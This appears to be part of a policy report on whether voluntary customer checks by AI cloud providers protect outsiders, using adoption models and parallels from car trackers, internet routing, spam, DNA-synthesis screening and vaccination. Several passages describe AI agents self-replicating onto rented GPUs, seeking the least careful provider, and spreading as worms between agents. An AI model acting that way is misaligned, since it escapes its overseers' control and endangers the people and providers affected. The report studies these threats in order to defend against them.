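| 90% | 88% | 69% |
| 95% | 79% | 46% |
| 99% | 68% | 19% |
| 100% | 65% | 10% |

These columns show no threshold like the one for a worm. Sharing makes almost no difference at 50% adoption but a large difference at 99%, and most of the benefit comes from the last few companies to adopt. Without sharing, a persistent customer has a better than even chance of getting past the checks even if every company adopts them.

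The figures without sharing assume that each company's detection is independent, which may be wrong. A customer with excellent forged documents might fool every adopter, and one with a bad forgery might fool none. If 10% of bad customers have documents that always work and the rest have ones that never do, a bad customer's chance of getting in is 69% at 90% adoption and 10% at full adoption, the same as with shared refusals. Sharing helps most when companies differ in what they catch, because one company's refusal can then stop a customer whom another would have accepted.

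Adoption in this model means the share of companies that use the check, or more precisely the share of the customer's applications that go to those companies. The share of computing capacity they hold can be a very misleading substitute. If only the 26 companies in SemiAnalysis's first ratings had adopted the check, it would have covered about 90% of rented GPUs, but a customer picking at random from the full list would still have been accepted on the first try about 86% of the time.

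Few customers would keep picking providers at random, because someone who has been refused can ask on a forum which companies do not check, and a company that wants such business may advertise that it does not. A customer who knows of one such company needs only one try to succeed, whether adoption is 10% or 99%. Misuse of rented machines is therefore a weakest-link harm, in which everyone's safety depends on the least careful provider the customer can reach.

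A check that most companies run still deters some people, because switching to a careless company takes time and that company may be full or expensive. These effects protect outsiders more as adoption rises, but they create no threshold above which the remaining careless company becomes harmless.

### Tasks that need a large cluster

If a task needs enough capacity, one careless company may not be able to supply it. Protection then begins when the capacity that non-adopters can offer is smaller than the task requires:

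total chips × (1 − coverage) × share available to a new customer < chips the task needs

Coverage here means the share of chips, so this is the only one of the three models in which a few very large adopters can provide most of the coverage.

Suppose the world's providers had 2 million suitable chips for rent, with a fifth of them, or 400,000, available to a new customer at any time. A training run of 10^26 calculations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, which is 8% of those available. Non-adopters could therefore supply the run until the check covered more than 92% of the available chips.

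The requirement changes quickly with the size of the task:

| Chips the task needs | Coverage at which non-adopters can no longer supply it |
|---|---|
| 32,000 | 92% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 800 | 99.8% |
| 16 | 99.996% |

For the gang with sixteen GPUs, the scale threshold is so close to full coverage that the problem is again a weakest-link one.

The market's size and the share of free chips are invented for the example, and several things would move the threshold in practice. It would be lower if the chips had to be in one place. At 95% coverage, non-adopters would have 100,000 chips. If they were 125 companies of equal size, like the long tail in SemiAnalysis's second ratings, each would own 800, and a run on 32,000 connected chips would need every chip at 40 of them. The threshold would be higher if a single large neocloud stayed out, or if a customer were willing to use 8,000 chips for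 a year instead of 32,000 for three months.

Hijacked household devices would not fill the gap, because a worm can infect a very large number of them and still have too little computing power for a large training run. Centrum.cz reports Anthropic's estimate that a network of devices comparable to Kimwolf, a large botnet, could run about 133,000 copies of a small model. The devices' combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips.

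### How cheaper capability moves the threshold

A scale threshold lasts only as long as the dangerous task requires many chips. When better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, the coverage required to prevent the task goes up. New chips have a similar effect because each one does more work.

Market growth adds to the problem even if coverage stays constant. Suppose the market in the example grows in one year from 2 million chips to 3 million, and the chips needed for the run fall from 32,000 to 16,000. A new customer could then find 600,000 free chips if nobody ran a check, and the run would need 2.7% of them instead of 8%. The required coverage would rise from 92% to about 97%, so a group of adopters that was once large enough could become too small without losing any members.

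The hardware needed for self-replication can shrink quickly. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B needed two H100s, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, and succeeded in 19% of attempts. The smaller and newer Qwen3.6-27B did better on one older A100, which cost $1 to $2 an hour. Air and colleagues note that it is also small enough for a high-end consumer GPU. Anyone who can run a model at home does not need a cloud provider, so providers' safety checks do not affect what that person does with it, however many providers adopt them.

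The threshold can therefore protect people from a new capability for a while, starting when only a huge cluster can produce it. This gives them time to prepare, but the protection weakens over time even if everyone follows the rules. Once someone publishes the finished model's file, the protection may end immediately for misuse that only requires running the model, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

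### Which harms have a threshold

Large training runs fit the scale model best, though ByteDance's plans in Malaysia show how far the market is from reaching the threshold.

Extortion, fraud and other crimes that need only a few GPUs are weakest-link harms. So are uploads of models that imitate real people, because the uploader needs only one host that will keep the file.

AI worms fit the spreading model, and so do infections that pass between agents. The spread of stolen login details from one breached company to the next may fit it too. The breach at Fireworks reached three of its customers, but those customers would count towards R0 only if the intruders then used their systems to attack someone else. Sutskever's scenario combines all three models, because agents look for the weakest neocloud, use its capacity to run copies, and may spread from there.

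No one appears to have published an estimate of the critical adoption fraction for AI providers under any of these models. For a worm, an estimate would need R0 between providers and the share of attacks that real checks block in each direction. For a large training run, it would need the number of chips that non-adopters could rent to a new customer. The 88% in the worked example follows from the values assumed for R0 and the two checks, so it is not a suitable target for the industry.

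## What comparable schemes in other industries have measured

Nobody has measured how much one cloud company's checks protect another company's customers. Researchers have measured similar effects on car owners, internet users and unvaccinated people, and have tested a voluntary scheme among companies that sell synthetic DNA. None of these fields closely matches AI computing, but the studies show what makes a check help or harm people it does not cover.

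### Hidden trackers in American cars

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden inside a car, with no outward sign of it. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch the transmitter on remotely and follow its signal. They recover 95% of stolen cars with LoJack, compared with roughly 60% of stolen cars overall, according to *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research.

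Thieves can't tell which cars have LoJack, a hidden transmitter, so any reduction in thefts it causes benefits every car owner in the area. Ayres and Levitt (1998) used this fact in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* to measure how much LoJack protects cars that don't have it. The working-paper version contrasts LoJack with barbed-wire fences and deadbolt locks, which criminals can see and which may lead them to target another house instead.

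The car-tracking system LoJack arrived in Massachusetts in 1986 and had reached 12 markets by the end of 1994. Ayres and Levitt found that its arrival coincided with a sharp fall in car theft in central cities and a smaller one in the rest of the state. They estimated that every three LoJacks in a central city prevented one theft a year. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so there was no sign that thieves had switched to them. The owner of a car with LoJack and the insurer received less than 10% of the total benefit.

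NBER also reports that theft fell after LoJack's introduction by 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. These raw figures may include the effects of other changes in the same years.

*Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2013) cites Ayres and Levitt's estimate that theft falls by 60% when only 2% of cars have LoJack transmitters. One likely reason is that thieves steal repeatedly. A thief who takes 50 cars a year at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of taking at least one with a transmitter, and the police may follow that car to the others. In Los Angeles, LoJack led to the break-up of 53 "chop shops", where criminals dismantle stolen cars and sell the parts.

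### Visible trackers in Mexico

In Mexico, thieves could recognise the car models that came with LoJack and avoid them, even though the transmitter was hidden. Ford installed LoJack free of charge in new cars of certain models, but only in four states, which include most of the Mexico City area and Guadalajara. The programme began with the Ford Windstar in one state in 2001, reached the other three in 2002, and covered nine models from 2003. Ford's distributors advertised it heavily in the local media.

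Gonzalez-Navarro used Mexican insurers' records of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004. He compared each group of cars with its own past, allowing for local trends. The common method of comparing places that have a policy with places that don't would have exaggerated LoJack's benefit if thieves had moved from the four states to the others, because the rise in thefts in the other states would have made the fall in the four look bigger.

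| Cars | Thefts a year before the programme | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| LoJack models in the four states | 247 | −119 |
| The same models in other states | 42 | +22 |
| Other models in the four states | 3,873 | −298 (not statistically significant) |
| Other models in other states | 824 | +42 (not statistically significant) |

Thefts of cars protected by LoJack fell by 48%. Thefts of the same models in other states rose by 52%, leaving owners there worse off. Those 22 extra thefts equal 18% of the 119 that LoJack prevented, which is the study's usual figure for displacement.

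The true figure could be much higher or lower, because the estimates for other models are very imprecise. The estimated fall of 298 has a standard error of 236, so the data are consistent with anything from about 760 fewer thefts a year to about 165 more. That range includes a rise of 119, which would mean that every prevented theft had moved to another model in the same state. Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear sign that thefts had moved in this way and thinks thieves were mostly supplying a market for parts, which must fit a particular model.

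Thefts of LoJack models rose most in the nearest group of states, up to about 320 kilometres from the programme, where they increased by 156%. The estimates for more distant states were smaller and not statistically significant. Distance does not limit a refused cloud customer, who can try another provider online. If he needs a particular chip, he can look for another company that rents it, much as the thieves looked for the same model in another state. Displacement among cloud companies could therefore be greater than 18%, at least for customers who need little capacity.

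The Mexican data also provide a small test of whether hidden protection helps owners who lack it. The recovery service was free for the first year and then cost about $100 a year, which only 60% of owners paid. Thieves could not tell which owners had paid by looking at their cars. The estimated reduction in theft was 51% in a car's first year and 44% in its second. If the reduction had shrunk in proportion to the number of subscribers, it would have fallen to about 31%. Owners who let the service lapse seem to have benefited from those who kept it, although Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may not have known that anyone had stopped paying.

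### Which of a provider's checks are hidden

Burglar alarms are another visible precaution, usually with a sign or a box on the wall. Coll's doctoral dissertation, *Alarming Behavior*, measures their effect on other homes by comparing a home's risk of burglary when some neighbours have alarms with its risk when none do. One of Coll's two methods uses the market shares of home insurers and the discounts they give for alarms. Both methods estimated how many burglaries alarms divert to homes without them. Coll still thought alarms were probably good for society on balance, which is possible if they prevent more burglaries than they divert.

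KYC checks are mostly visible. The sign-up page shows whether a cloud company requires a passport or only a card number, so a customer with false documents can avoid the companies that ask for more. In this respect KYC is closer to Ford's programme than to LoJack in Boston.

Providers can conceal more about how they monitor customers after sign-up. A gang may not know which providers examine outbound traffic for attacks, or which patterns lead them to investigate. If some providers monitor carefully and outsiders can't tell which, a gang runs a risk wherever it rents, which gives some protection to customers of providers that don't monitor.

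A hidden check protects people outside the scheme only if attackers who are detected lose more than an account. A thief caught in a car with a hidden LoJack tracker may go to prison and lose his chop shop, but a gang whose cloud account is closed can open one with another provider the same afternoon, and it now knows which company to avoid. To protect outsiders, the check would probably have to lead to the gang itself, for instance through a report to the police, or deprive it of something hard to replace, such as a convincing false identity.

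Hidden checks also make it harder for outsiders to know whether a provider checks anything. A company that says nothing about monitoring might be silent because secrecy protects others, or because it does no monitoring.

### Filters on internet routes

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, and two of their security practices affect outsiders in different ways. The simpler one guards against forged addresses. Every packet of data carries its sender's address, and attackers can forge that address to send floods of unwanted replies to a victim. A network can drop outgoing packets whose source address is not one of its own, which is almost purely an outgoing check.

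Luckie, Beverly and colleagues (2019), in *Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation*, measured how many networks filter out packets with forged addresses. Volunteers ran a program that tried to send such packets and recorded whether they left the network. In the year to August 2019, at least a quarter of the networks tested did not filter them. Appeals to network operators led to repairs in 352 blocks of addresses, but about ten times as many blocks remained unrepaired.

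Selfishness may explain part of the gap, because the network that pays for the filter gets so little from it. Neglect or technical difficulty probably explains some of it too, because at least two-thirds of the networks also let in packets from outside that falsely claimed to come from inside. Blocking those packets would mainly have protected the networks themselves.

The study measured adoption among networks with volunteers, not how many attacks the filters prevented. An attacker needs access to a machine on only one unfiltered network, so filtering three-quarters of networks may prevent far fewer than three-quarters of attacks.

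The other practice, route origin validation, protects against false routing announcements. Networks announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and a network can announce somebody else's addresses by mistake or to intercept the traffic. The owner of a block of addresses can publish a signed record of which network may announce it. Other networks can then reject announcements that contradict the record.

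A network that doesn't validate routes can benefit from one that does. Suppose a small internet company gets all its connections through a large carrier. If the carrier rejects a false route, the small company never receives it and is protected without doing any validation itself. But if an address owner publishes an incorrect record, the carrier may reject a legitimate route, and the small company can no longer reach that destination.

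Validation doesn't fully protect the networks that adopt it, either. A network that validates routes may pass traffic to a neighbour that doesn't, and if that neighbour has accepted a false route, it will send the traffic to the wrong place.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *RoVista*, tested whether more than 28,000 networks could reach addresses whose announcements contradicted the published records. Validation gave 63.8% of the networks at least some protection, but only 12.3% full protection. These figures include both the protection a network provides for itself and the protection it receives from its carriers. Madory and Snijders (2022), in *How much does RPKI ROV reduce the propagation of invalid routes?*, found that routes contradicting a record spread between half and two-thirds less widely than others. By May 2024, owners had published records for more than half of the routes in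 the main (IPv4) routing table, though a record protects nobody until other networks check it.

The benefit has grown gradually, and it depends heavily on which networks validate, because one large carrier can protect thousands of smaller networks behind it. Cloud companies that supply resellers are in a similar position. If a cloud company blocks attacks leaving its machines, the block also applies to its resellers' customers, even if the resellers have no checks.

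### Spam after McColo and stricter domain registration

McColo was a hosting company in California whose customers included the operators of several large botnets, networks of hijacked computers that sent spam. On 11 November 2008, the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet cut it off. Spam fell immediately. Estimates of the worldwide drop varied, but many were around two-thirds. People benefited whether or not their email provider had acted.

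Spam was back to its earlier level by the second half of March 2009, according to Google, which ran a large spam-filtering service called Postini. The botnets' operators had moved their control servers elsewhere, and Google thought spammers were changing their methods to avoid another disruption.

A temporary disruption can be worthwhile even when displacement is eventually complete. If spam fell by two-thirds and then rose steadily to its old level over about 18 weeks, the disruption prevented roughly six weeks' worth of normal spam.

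By disconnecting McColo, the carriers removed a careless provider from the market, whereas a check that one provider applies to its own customers can send them to a careless one. A supplier of machines or network connections could likewise cut off a GPU cloud that ignores complaints. McColo's removal was unusually effective at first because the botnets depended on that one host. A gang that already rents from several small clouds would lose less when one of them closed.

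Domain registration is closer to KYC. Spammers need a steady supply of new web addresses because filters soon block the old ones. *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) used registration records and collections of spam to study two attempts to restrict that supply. In late 2009, the organisation that runs .cn addresses began requiring more documents from applicants. In late 2010, eNom, one of the largest companies selling domain names, agreed to take down illegal online pharmacies reported by LegitScript, a monitoring company.

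After the Chinese change, spammers switched from new .cn addresses to other endings, especially .ru. The stricter rules worked for .cn, but people receiving the spam were little better off if it advertised the same pharmacy at a .ru address. Domain names resemble small GPU rentals in that many companies sell nearly the same thing and a customer can switch in minutes. But spammers need new domain names constantly, so higher prices or extra paperwork add up for them as they wouldn't for someone who needs to rent sixteen GPUs once.

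### Companies that make DNA to order

DNA synthesis companies are probably the closest parallel to cloud companies with voluntary know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They make DNA from genetic sequences that laboratories send them. Many compare each order with databases of dangerous viruses and toxins, and check who the customer is. Unlike a cloud company, which generally can't read its customers' work, a DNA company has to read the order to fill it.

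Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 and agreed on a common screening method, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). A common estimate is that IGSC members account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis. Another estimate gives Chinese companies 40% of the market. Both can be true only if IGSC members make at least half of the Chinese companies' sales. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which warns that a single lax supplier could defeat the system for everyone.

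Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026), in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, tested the voluntary system with law enforcement's knowledge. They ordered disguised pieces of the genetic sequences for ricin, a poison, and for the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. Of the 38 companies they tried, 36 shipped pieces of the influenza sequence. Only one of the 36 asked for evidence that the customer was authorised, and it asked about ricin but shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

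IGSC membership made little difference to whether a company shipped the order. Of the 25 companies outside the consortium, 24 shipped it, as did 12 of the other 13. Epstein and colleagues count 12 IGSC members in the test, so at least 11 members shipped it.

Several IGSC members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences but shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless on its own. The test therefore does not show that 36 companies failed to recognise the sequences. These members could not know what other companies were sending to the same customer, and cloud companies would have the same difficulty with a customer who split a training run among them.

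The IGSC called the study misleading. It said that the companies knew the orders came from people connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and that its members had screened correctly. Edison and colleagues say they used a pseudonym with no publications in molecular biology and the office address of a non-profit organisation with no laboratory. They also ordered again from eight US companies outside the IGSC, several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to those companies. All eight shipped undisguised pieces of the influenza sequence without asking for authorisation. The IGSC's objection does not explain that result because it concerns only the IGSC's own members.

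The first round of tests reflects practice in October 2023, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Some operators of screening software have since said they would update it. In a separate test published in October 2025, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations used AI to design proteins that got past some screening tools. The resulting software patch caught 97% of the dangerous orders.

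These tests show whether companies would have stopped particular orders, and in 2023 the companies mostly did not. The tests don't measure how many attacks screening has prevented. Deliberate attacks with synthetic viruses would be very rare, so even a good system might not visibly change the number of victims.

### Keeping DNA buyers uncertain

Supporters of DNA screening have proposed something similar to LoJack's hidden transmitters. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, published in June 2026, sets a goal of "strategic ambiguity" by 2030, which means that a would-be attacker can't easily find out which companies might let an order through. Its other three goals for 2030 are that more than 80% of companies screen both orders and customers, that 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests, and that legitimate customers can still buy DNA cheaply and easily.

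A simple calculation shows why it matters whether an attacker knows which companies screen. Suppose 80% of companies screen, those companies recognise a dangerous order 90% of the time, and the attacker chooses companies at random. His first order has a 72% chance of being detected. If companies only refuse him, he can keep trying, and he has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. If the first company to detect him reports him and the police stop him, his chance of success is 28%. But if he knows which companies don't screen, he can order from one of them, and screening by the other 80% gives no protection.

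Reporting therefore matters as much as secrecy. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the non-profit Sentinel Bio, that reporting signs of misuse to law enforcement is an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders. They also acknowledge that technical advances could make screening less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would emphasise it less.

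### What US law now requires of DNA buyers

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and strengthened it in 2023. The Biden administration then decided that federally funded researchers should buy only from companies that screened, starting in April 2025. President Trump cancelled that framework in May 2025 and promised a replacement.

The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Recipients of federal money for the life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. To be certified, suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, and report suspicious orders. A researcher who breaks the rules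 can lose federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The policy doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. That would extend the policy's protection beyond the buyers it covers, but nothing requires it. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to screen. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, quotes Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the 36-of-38 test, as hoping that the policy will lead companies to screen all their customers. In the same report, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy applies only in the United States, and Drew Endy of Stanford University questions whether NIST will have enough money to carry it out.

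Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could go further. S. 3741 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that a rule on access to the US market could also lead foreign companies to screen.

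France offers some evidence that such effects occur. In 2024 it publicised a rule covering certain pieces of DNA from dangerous organisms. Edison and colleagues report that use of screening tools then rose markedly among companies serving French researchers, including some that had turned down free tools. Customers elsewhere would gain some protection if those companies now screen every order, but Edison and colleagues do not say how many do.

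### Vaccinated children and their neighbours

Vaccination provides the best measurement of protection for people who did not adopt a precaution. Loeb and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of Influenza Vaccination of Children on Infection Rates in Hutterite Communities*, ran a randomised trial in 49 rural religious colonies in Canada. Children in some colonies received an influenza vaccine, and those in the others received a hepatitis A vaccine, which has no effect on influenza. Among people who received neither, 3.1% caught influenza in the colonies with the influenza vaccine, compared with 7.6% in the others. After adjustment, vaccinating the children reduced other people's risk by 61%, with a wide uncertainty range (8% to 83%). The colonies were small and fairly isolated, so the virus had few other ways in. An AI worm that attacks at random might behave like the virus, but an extortion gang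 that chooses which cloud company to attack would not.

The table lists the measured effects in all five fields. None of the studies observed a level of adoption above which non-adopters became safe.

| Scheme | Effect on non-adopters | Displacement | Threshold seen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden car trackers, United States | Fewer thefts for all car owners | No appreciable change in other crimes | No; large effect at an estimated 2% coverage |
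| Car trackers in known models, Mexico | 52% more thefts of the same models in other states | 18% of prevented thefts moved to other states; movement to other models uncertain | No |
| Filtering forged internet addresses | Benefits other networks; fall in attacks not measured | Not measured | No; at least a quarter of tested networks did not filter in 2019 |
| Route origin validation | Protection from carriers that validate; lost connections when records are wrong | Not measured | No; false routes spread half to two-thirds less widely |
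| Disconnection of McColo | Much less spam for everyone, for about four months | Spam returned to its earlier level | No |
| Stricter domain registration | Net effect on spam not measured | Spammers moved from .cn to other endings, especially .ru | No |
| DNA screening | Attacks prevented not measured; 36 of 38 companies shipped test orders | Not measured | No |
| Influenza vaccination of children | 61% lower risk for people without the vaccine | None, because a virus does not choose its targets | No; the trial did not compare levels of coverage |

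## What the checks cost and why providers free-ride

A provider that checks its customers pays for the check, but much of the protection goes to others, including hospitals, rival providers and people with no connection to the provider. A rival that skips the check free-rides by getting some of that protection without paying for it. The provider's share of the benefit may be no larger than that of American car owners who bought LoJack, a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Those owners and their insurers received less than a tenth of its benefit.

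### What an identity check costs

The most detailed public cost figures come from the 2024 US proposal to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In the Federal Register (2024), the Department of Commerce assumed that an operations manager would need about 20 minutes to verify a new customer. At $118 an hour, including overheads, that is $39 per account. Each provider would also spend $9,440 to design its programme, then between $4,872 and $39,624 a year to keep it up to date, and between $1,729 and $3,617 to certify to the government that it complied.

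Updating and certification cost about the same regardless of how many customers a provider has, so small providers pay more per customer. At the lower estimates for both, a provider with 100 new foreign accounts a year would pay about $105 per account, and one with 1,000 would pay about $46.

The Department estimated that the rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because it was unclear how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure is based on 25 providers. The high figure adds 1,812 telecommunications resellers, most of which the Department did not expect to be selling cloud services. The Department lacked the data to put a monetary value on the benefits.

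The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, thought the estimates were far too low. One member calculated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to start verifying identities, over 100 times the Department's estimate of $9,440. Most sign-up pages can take a payment but can't compare a passport with a live photograph, and the company would have to store the documents securely for years. The Coalition also cited a survey of banks in which each customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

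The Coalition was campaigning against the rule, and a review that takes a bank months is probably far more thorough than a GPU renter would need. But the Department counted only the time of managers and lawyers. It left out engineering and lost sales, and lost sales may be the largest cost.

Suppose a customer wants sixteen H100 chips for a month at $2.50 an hour each. The bill is $28,800, and a provider with a 20% profit margin earns $5,760. If the identity check puts off or wrongly refuses 3% of honest customers like this one, the provider loses an average of $173 in profit per applicant, more than four times the $39 it spends on staff time.

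The Coalition expected many customers to leave, because ordinary people value their privacy and companies dislike revealing who owns them. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, added that foreign providers generally don't verify identity, so these customers could switch to them. Customers abroad might also object to the US government seeing their records. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) mentions French AI experts who warned President Macron that the American plans threatened privacy and trade secrets.

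Monitoring also costs money. The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari tested would raise about 300 false alarms for every 10,000 jobs that were not training. If each alarm takes two hours to investigate at $118 an hour, those 300 would cost the provider about $71,000.

Legal exposure can discourage a provider from looking for abuse, because a provider that doesn't look has nothing awkward to report. The US proposal included civil and criminal penalties for failing to run an identification programme, while privacy laws elsewhere penalise companies that mishandle the information they collect. Voci also warned that telling other companies or the government about a threat can increase a provider's liability. He thought legal and reputational worries might discourage small businesses from searching for malicious activity on their own systems.

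### Customers who pay not to be watched

Large AI customers want their cloud company to see as little as possible. On 21 October 2026 CoreWeave, which counts nine of the ten leading developers of foundation models among its customers, announced a "Zero Trust AI Framework" meant to give them that. It has six parts:

- Customers keep the encryption keys to their stored data.
- CoreWeave's staff can enter a customer's machines only when the customer approves it, for a particular purpose.
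- Customers can verify the hardware and software that run their work before releasing any secrets to it.
- Nvidia's confidential computing will protect models, data and code while they are in use. CoreWeave plans to start with some bare-metal machines but had not yet delivered this when it made the announcement.
- CoreWeave does not train models of its own on customers' data.
- CoreWeave encrypts traffic on its backbone network.

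CoreWeave presents the framework as replacing promises with technical controls, though its commitment not to train on customers' data is still a promise. The framework improves security because an intruder or a dishonest employee at CoreWeave would find less to steal. CoreWeave still has customers' names, payment details and chip-hours, so it could run KYC checks and roughly guess what type of work they are doing.

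If CoreWeave can't read a customer's stored files or see inside a running machine, it can't run checks that require inspecting what the customer is doing. It could have kept that access and used it to protect people who aren't its customers, but its customers are paying for it not to have that access.

### When adopting alone does not pay

Even a check that protects the provider itself may not be worth buying if other providers don't adopt it. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) shows this for airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen.

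Suppose two cloud providers, A and B, resell each other's capacity, so an intruder in one may reach the other. A provider without a safety check has a probability p of a direct break-in, which would cost it L, and a probability q of passing a break-in to the other, even if the other has the check. The check costs c and removes the risk of a direct break-in. A second break-in does no further damage.

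If B has adopted the check, A faces only the direct risk, and its own check saves it pL. If B has not adopted it, A's check is worth only pL(1 − q), because there is a probability q that A suffers the loss through B anyway and its own check saves nothing.

With p = 0.2, q = 0.3 and L = 100, A adopts alone if the check costs less than 14, and adopts after B if it costs less than 20. These are the expected costs to each provider when the check costs 17:

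| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts | A: 17, B: 17 | A: 47, B: 20 |
| A does not adopt | A: 20, B: 47 | A: 44, B: 44 |

The outcome is stable when both providers have the check and when neither does. If both have it, a provider that dropped it would raise its own cost from 17 to 20. If neither has it, adopting it together would cut each provider's cost from 44 to 17, but a provider that adopted it alone would raise its own cost to 47.

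If the check costs 30, a provider won't adopt it even if it is sure the other provider will, because 30 is more than the 20 the check can save it. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which neither adopts and each expects to lose 44, though each would pay only 30 if both adopted.

The width of the cost range with two stable outcomes depends on what q means. Kunreuther and Heal introduce q as the chance that an airline passes on a dangerous bag it has already accepted, but their cost formulas treat it as the overall chance of contamination. If 0.3 were only the chance that an intruder who had already broken into B then reached A, the overall chance would be 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. A would then adopt alone at any cost below 18.8, and the range would shrink from 14–20 to 18.8–20. Cloud providers therefore get stuck at zero adoption only if a break-in at one is quite likely to spread to another.

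### The adoption tipping point

With more than two providers, each one's decision depends on how many of the others lack the check. Suppose m of them do, and each may independently contaminate A with probability q. A escapes all of them with probability (1 − q)^m, so the check is worth:

pL × (1 − q)^m

Kunreuther and Heal consider a computer network in which no machine is protected and one compromised machine can infect all the others. They show that the value of protecting a single machine falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

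With 20 providers, p, L and the cost of 17 as before, and q lowered to 0.03, the check is worth only 11.2 to the first provider to adopt it. Its value to a provider rises to 16.7 when six others lack the check, and to 17.2 when five do. Once 14 providers have committed to the check, each of the remaining six has only five others without it, so the check is worth more than the 17 it costs. The tipping point is therefore 14 of the 20 providers, or 70%.

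Reaching the tipping point does not make non-adopters safe. With 14 adopters, a provider without the check still has a 31% chance of a loss, compared with 55% if no provider has adopted it. The tipping point is separate from the critical adoption fraction, at which the harm stops, and an industry could reach either without the other.

Real providers have different costs. Heal and Kunreuther later extended the model to companies that differ from one another and gave conditions for cascades, in which one adoption leads to the next. Suppose q is 0.3 again and a check costs three providers 9, 13 and 19. The check is worth 9.8 to a provider when neither of the others has it, 14 when one has it, and 20 when both do. The provider with a cost of 9 adopts on its own, which makes adoption worthwhile for the provider with a cost of 13, and then for the one with a cost of 19. If the lowest cost had been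 10 instead of 9, no provider would have adopted first.

### When other companies' checks make yours less valuable

Lelarge and Bolot found that adoption by others can also have the opposite effect, depending on how good the check is. In their network model, a strong check stops both direct attacks and attacks from a neighbour, whereas a weak one stops only direct attacks. The table shows the most that a company facing a $1 million loss should pay for each kind of check, using the earlier example's 1% chance of a direct hit and 50% chance that an affected neighbour passes the attack on.

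| Check | Nobody else has it | Half the others have it | All the others have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $990,000 | $890,000 | $10,000 |
| Partial (cuts the 50% chance to 10%) | $360,000 | $450,000 | $10,000 |
| Weak | $70 | $70 | $10,000 |

With the weak check, a company surrounded by unprotected neighbours will almost certainly be hit through one of them, so removing its own 1% direct risk is nearly worthless. Once everyone else is protected, that 1% is the only risk left. At any price between $70 and $10,000, no company gains by switching alone, whether everyone has the check or nobody does, which is tipping as in Kunreuther and Heal's model.

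The strong check leads companies to free-ride. The first buyers avoid an almost certain loss, but each purchase makes the remaining companies safer and less willing to pay. At a price of $100,000, adoption stops at about 81%. All companies adopt only if the price is below $10,000.

A better check can have fewer users. Lelarge and Bolot explain that companies with only a partial check have to pool their efforts to get acceptable security, but when the check improves, some stop paying and rely on the rest. By their equations, at a price of $300,000, about 98% of companies would adopt the partial check and 77% the strong one. The strong check still leaves fewer victims, about 7% of companies compared with 10%, so lower adoption does not necessarily mean more victims.

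### Why blocking outgoing harm lowers adoption

In the firewall model of Khouzani and colleagues, better protection against outgoing attacks can lower adoption so much that more attacks succeed.

A simplified version of the model, which ignores the time it takes to remove an intruder, shows why. Suppose an internet provider would suffer 100 successful attacks a year if nobody had a firewall. A firewall blocks 80% of incoming attacks and costs its owner as much per year as 60 successful attacks would. If firewalls don't block outgoing attacks, a provider with one suffers 20 attacks and a provider without one suffers 100. Preventing those 80 attacks is worth more than the firewall costs, so every provider buys one.

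If other providers' firewalls stop a quarter of all attacks at the source, a provider without a firewall faces 75 attacks instead of 100, and a provider with one faces 15 instead of 20. Both are safer, but the one that paid nothing gains five times as much. A firewall now spares its owner 60 attacks instead of 80. Avoiding 60 attacks is worth exactly what the firewall costs, so no more providers adopt one.

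| Outgoing attacks the firewall blocks | Providers that adopt | Average successful attacks per provider |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 15 |
| 40% | 63% | 38 |
| 80% | 31% | 56 |

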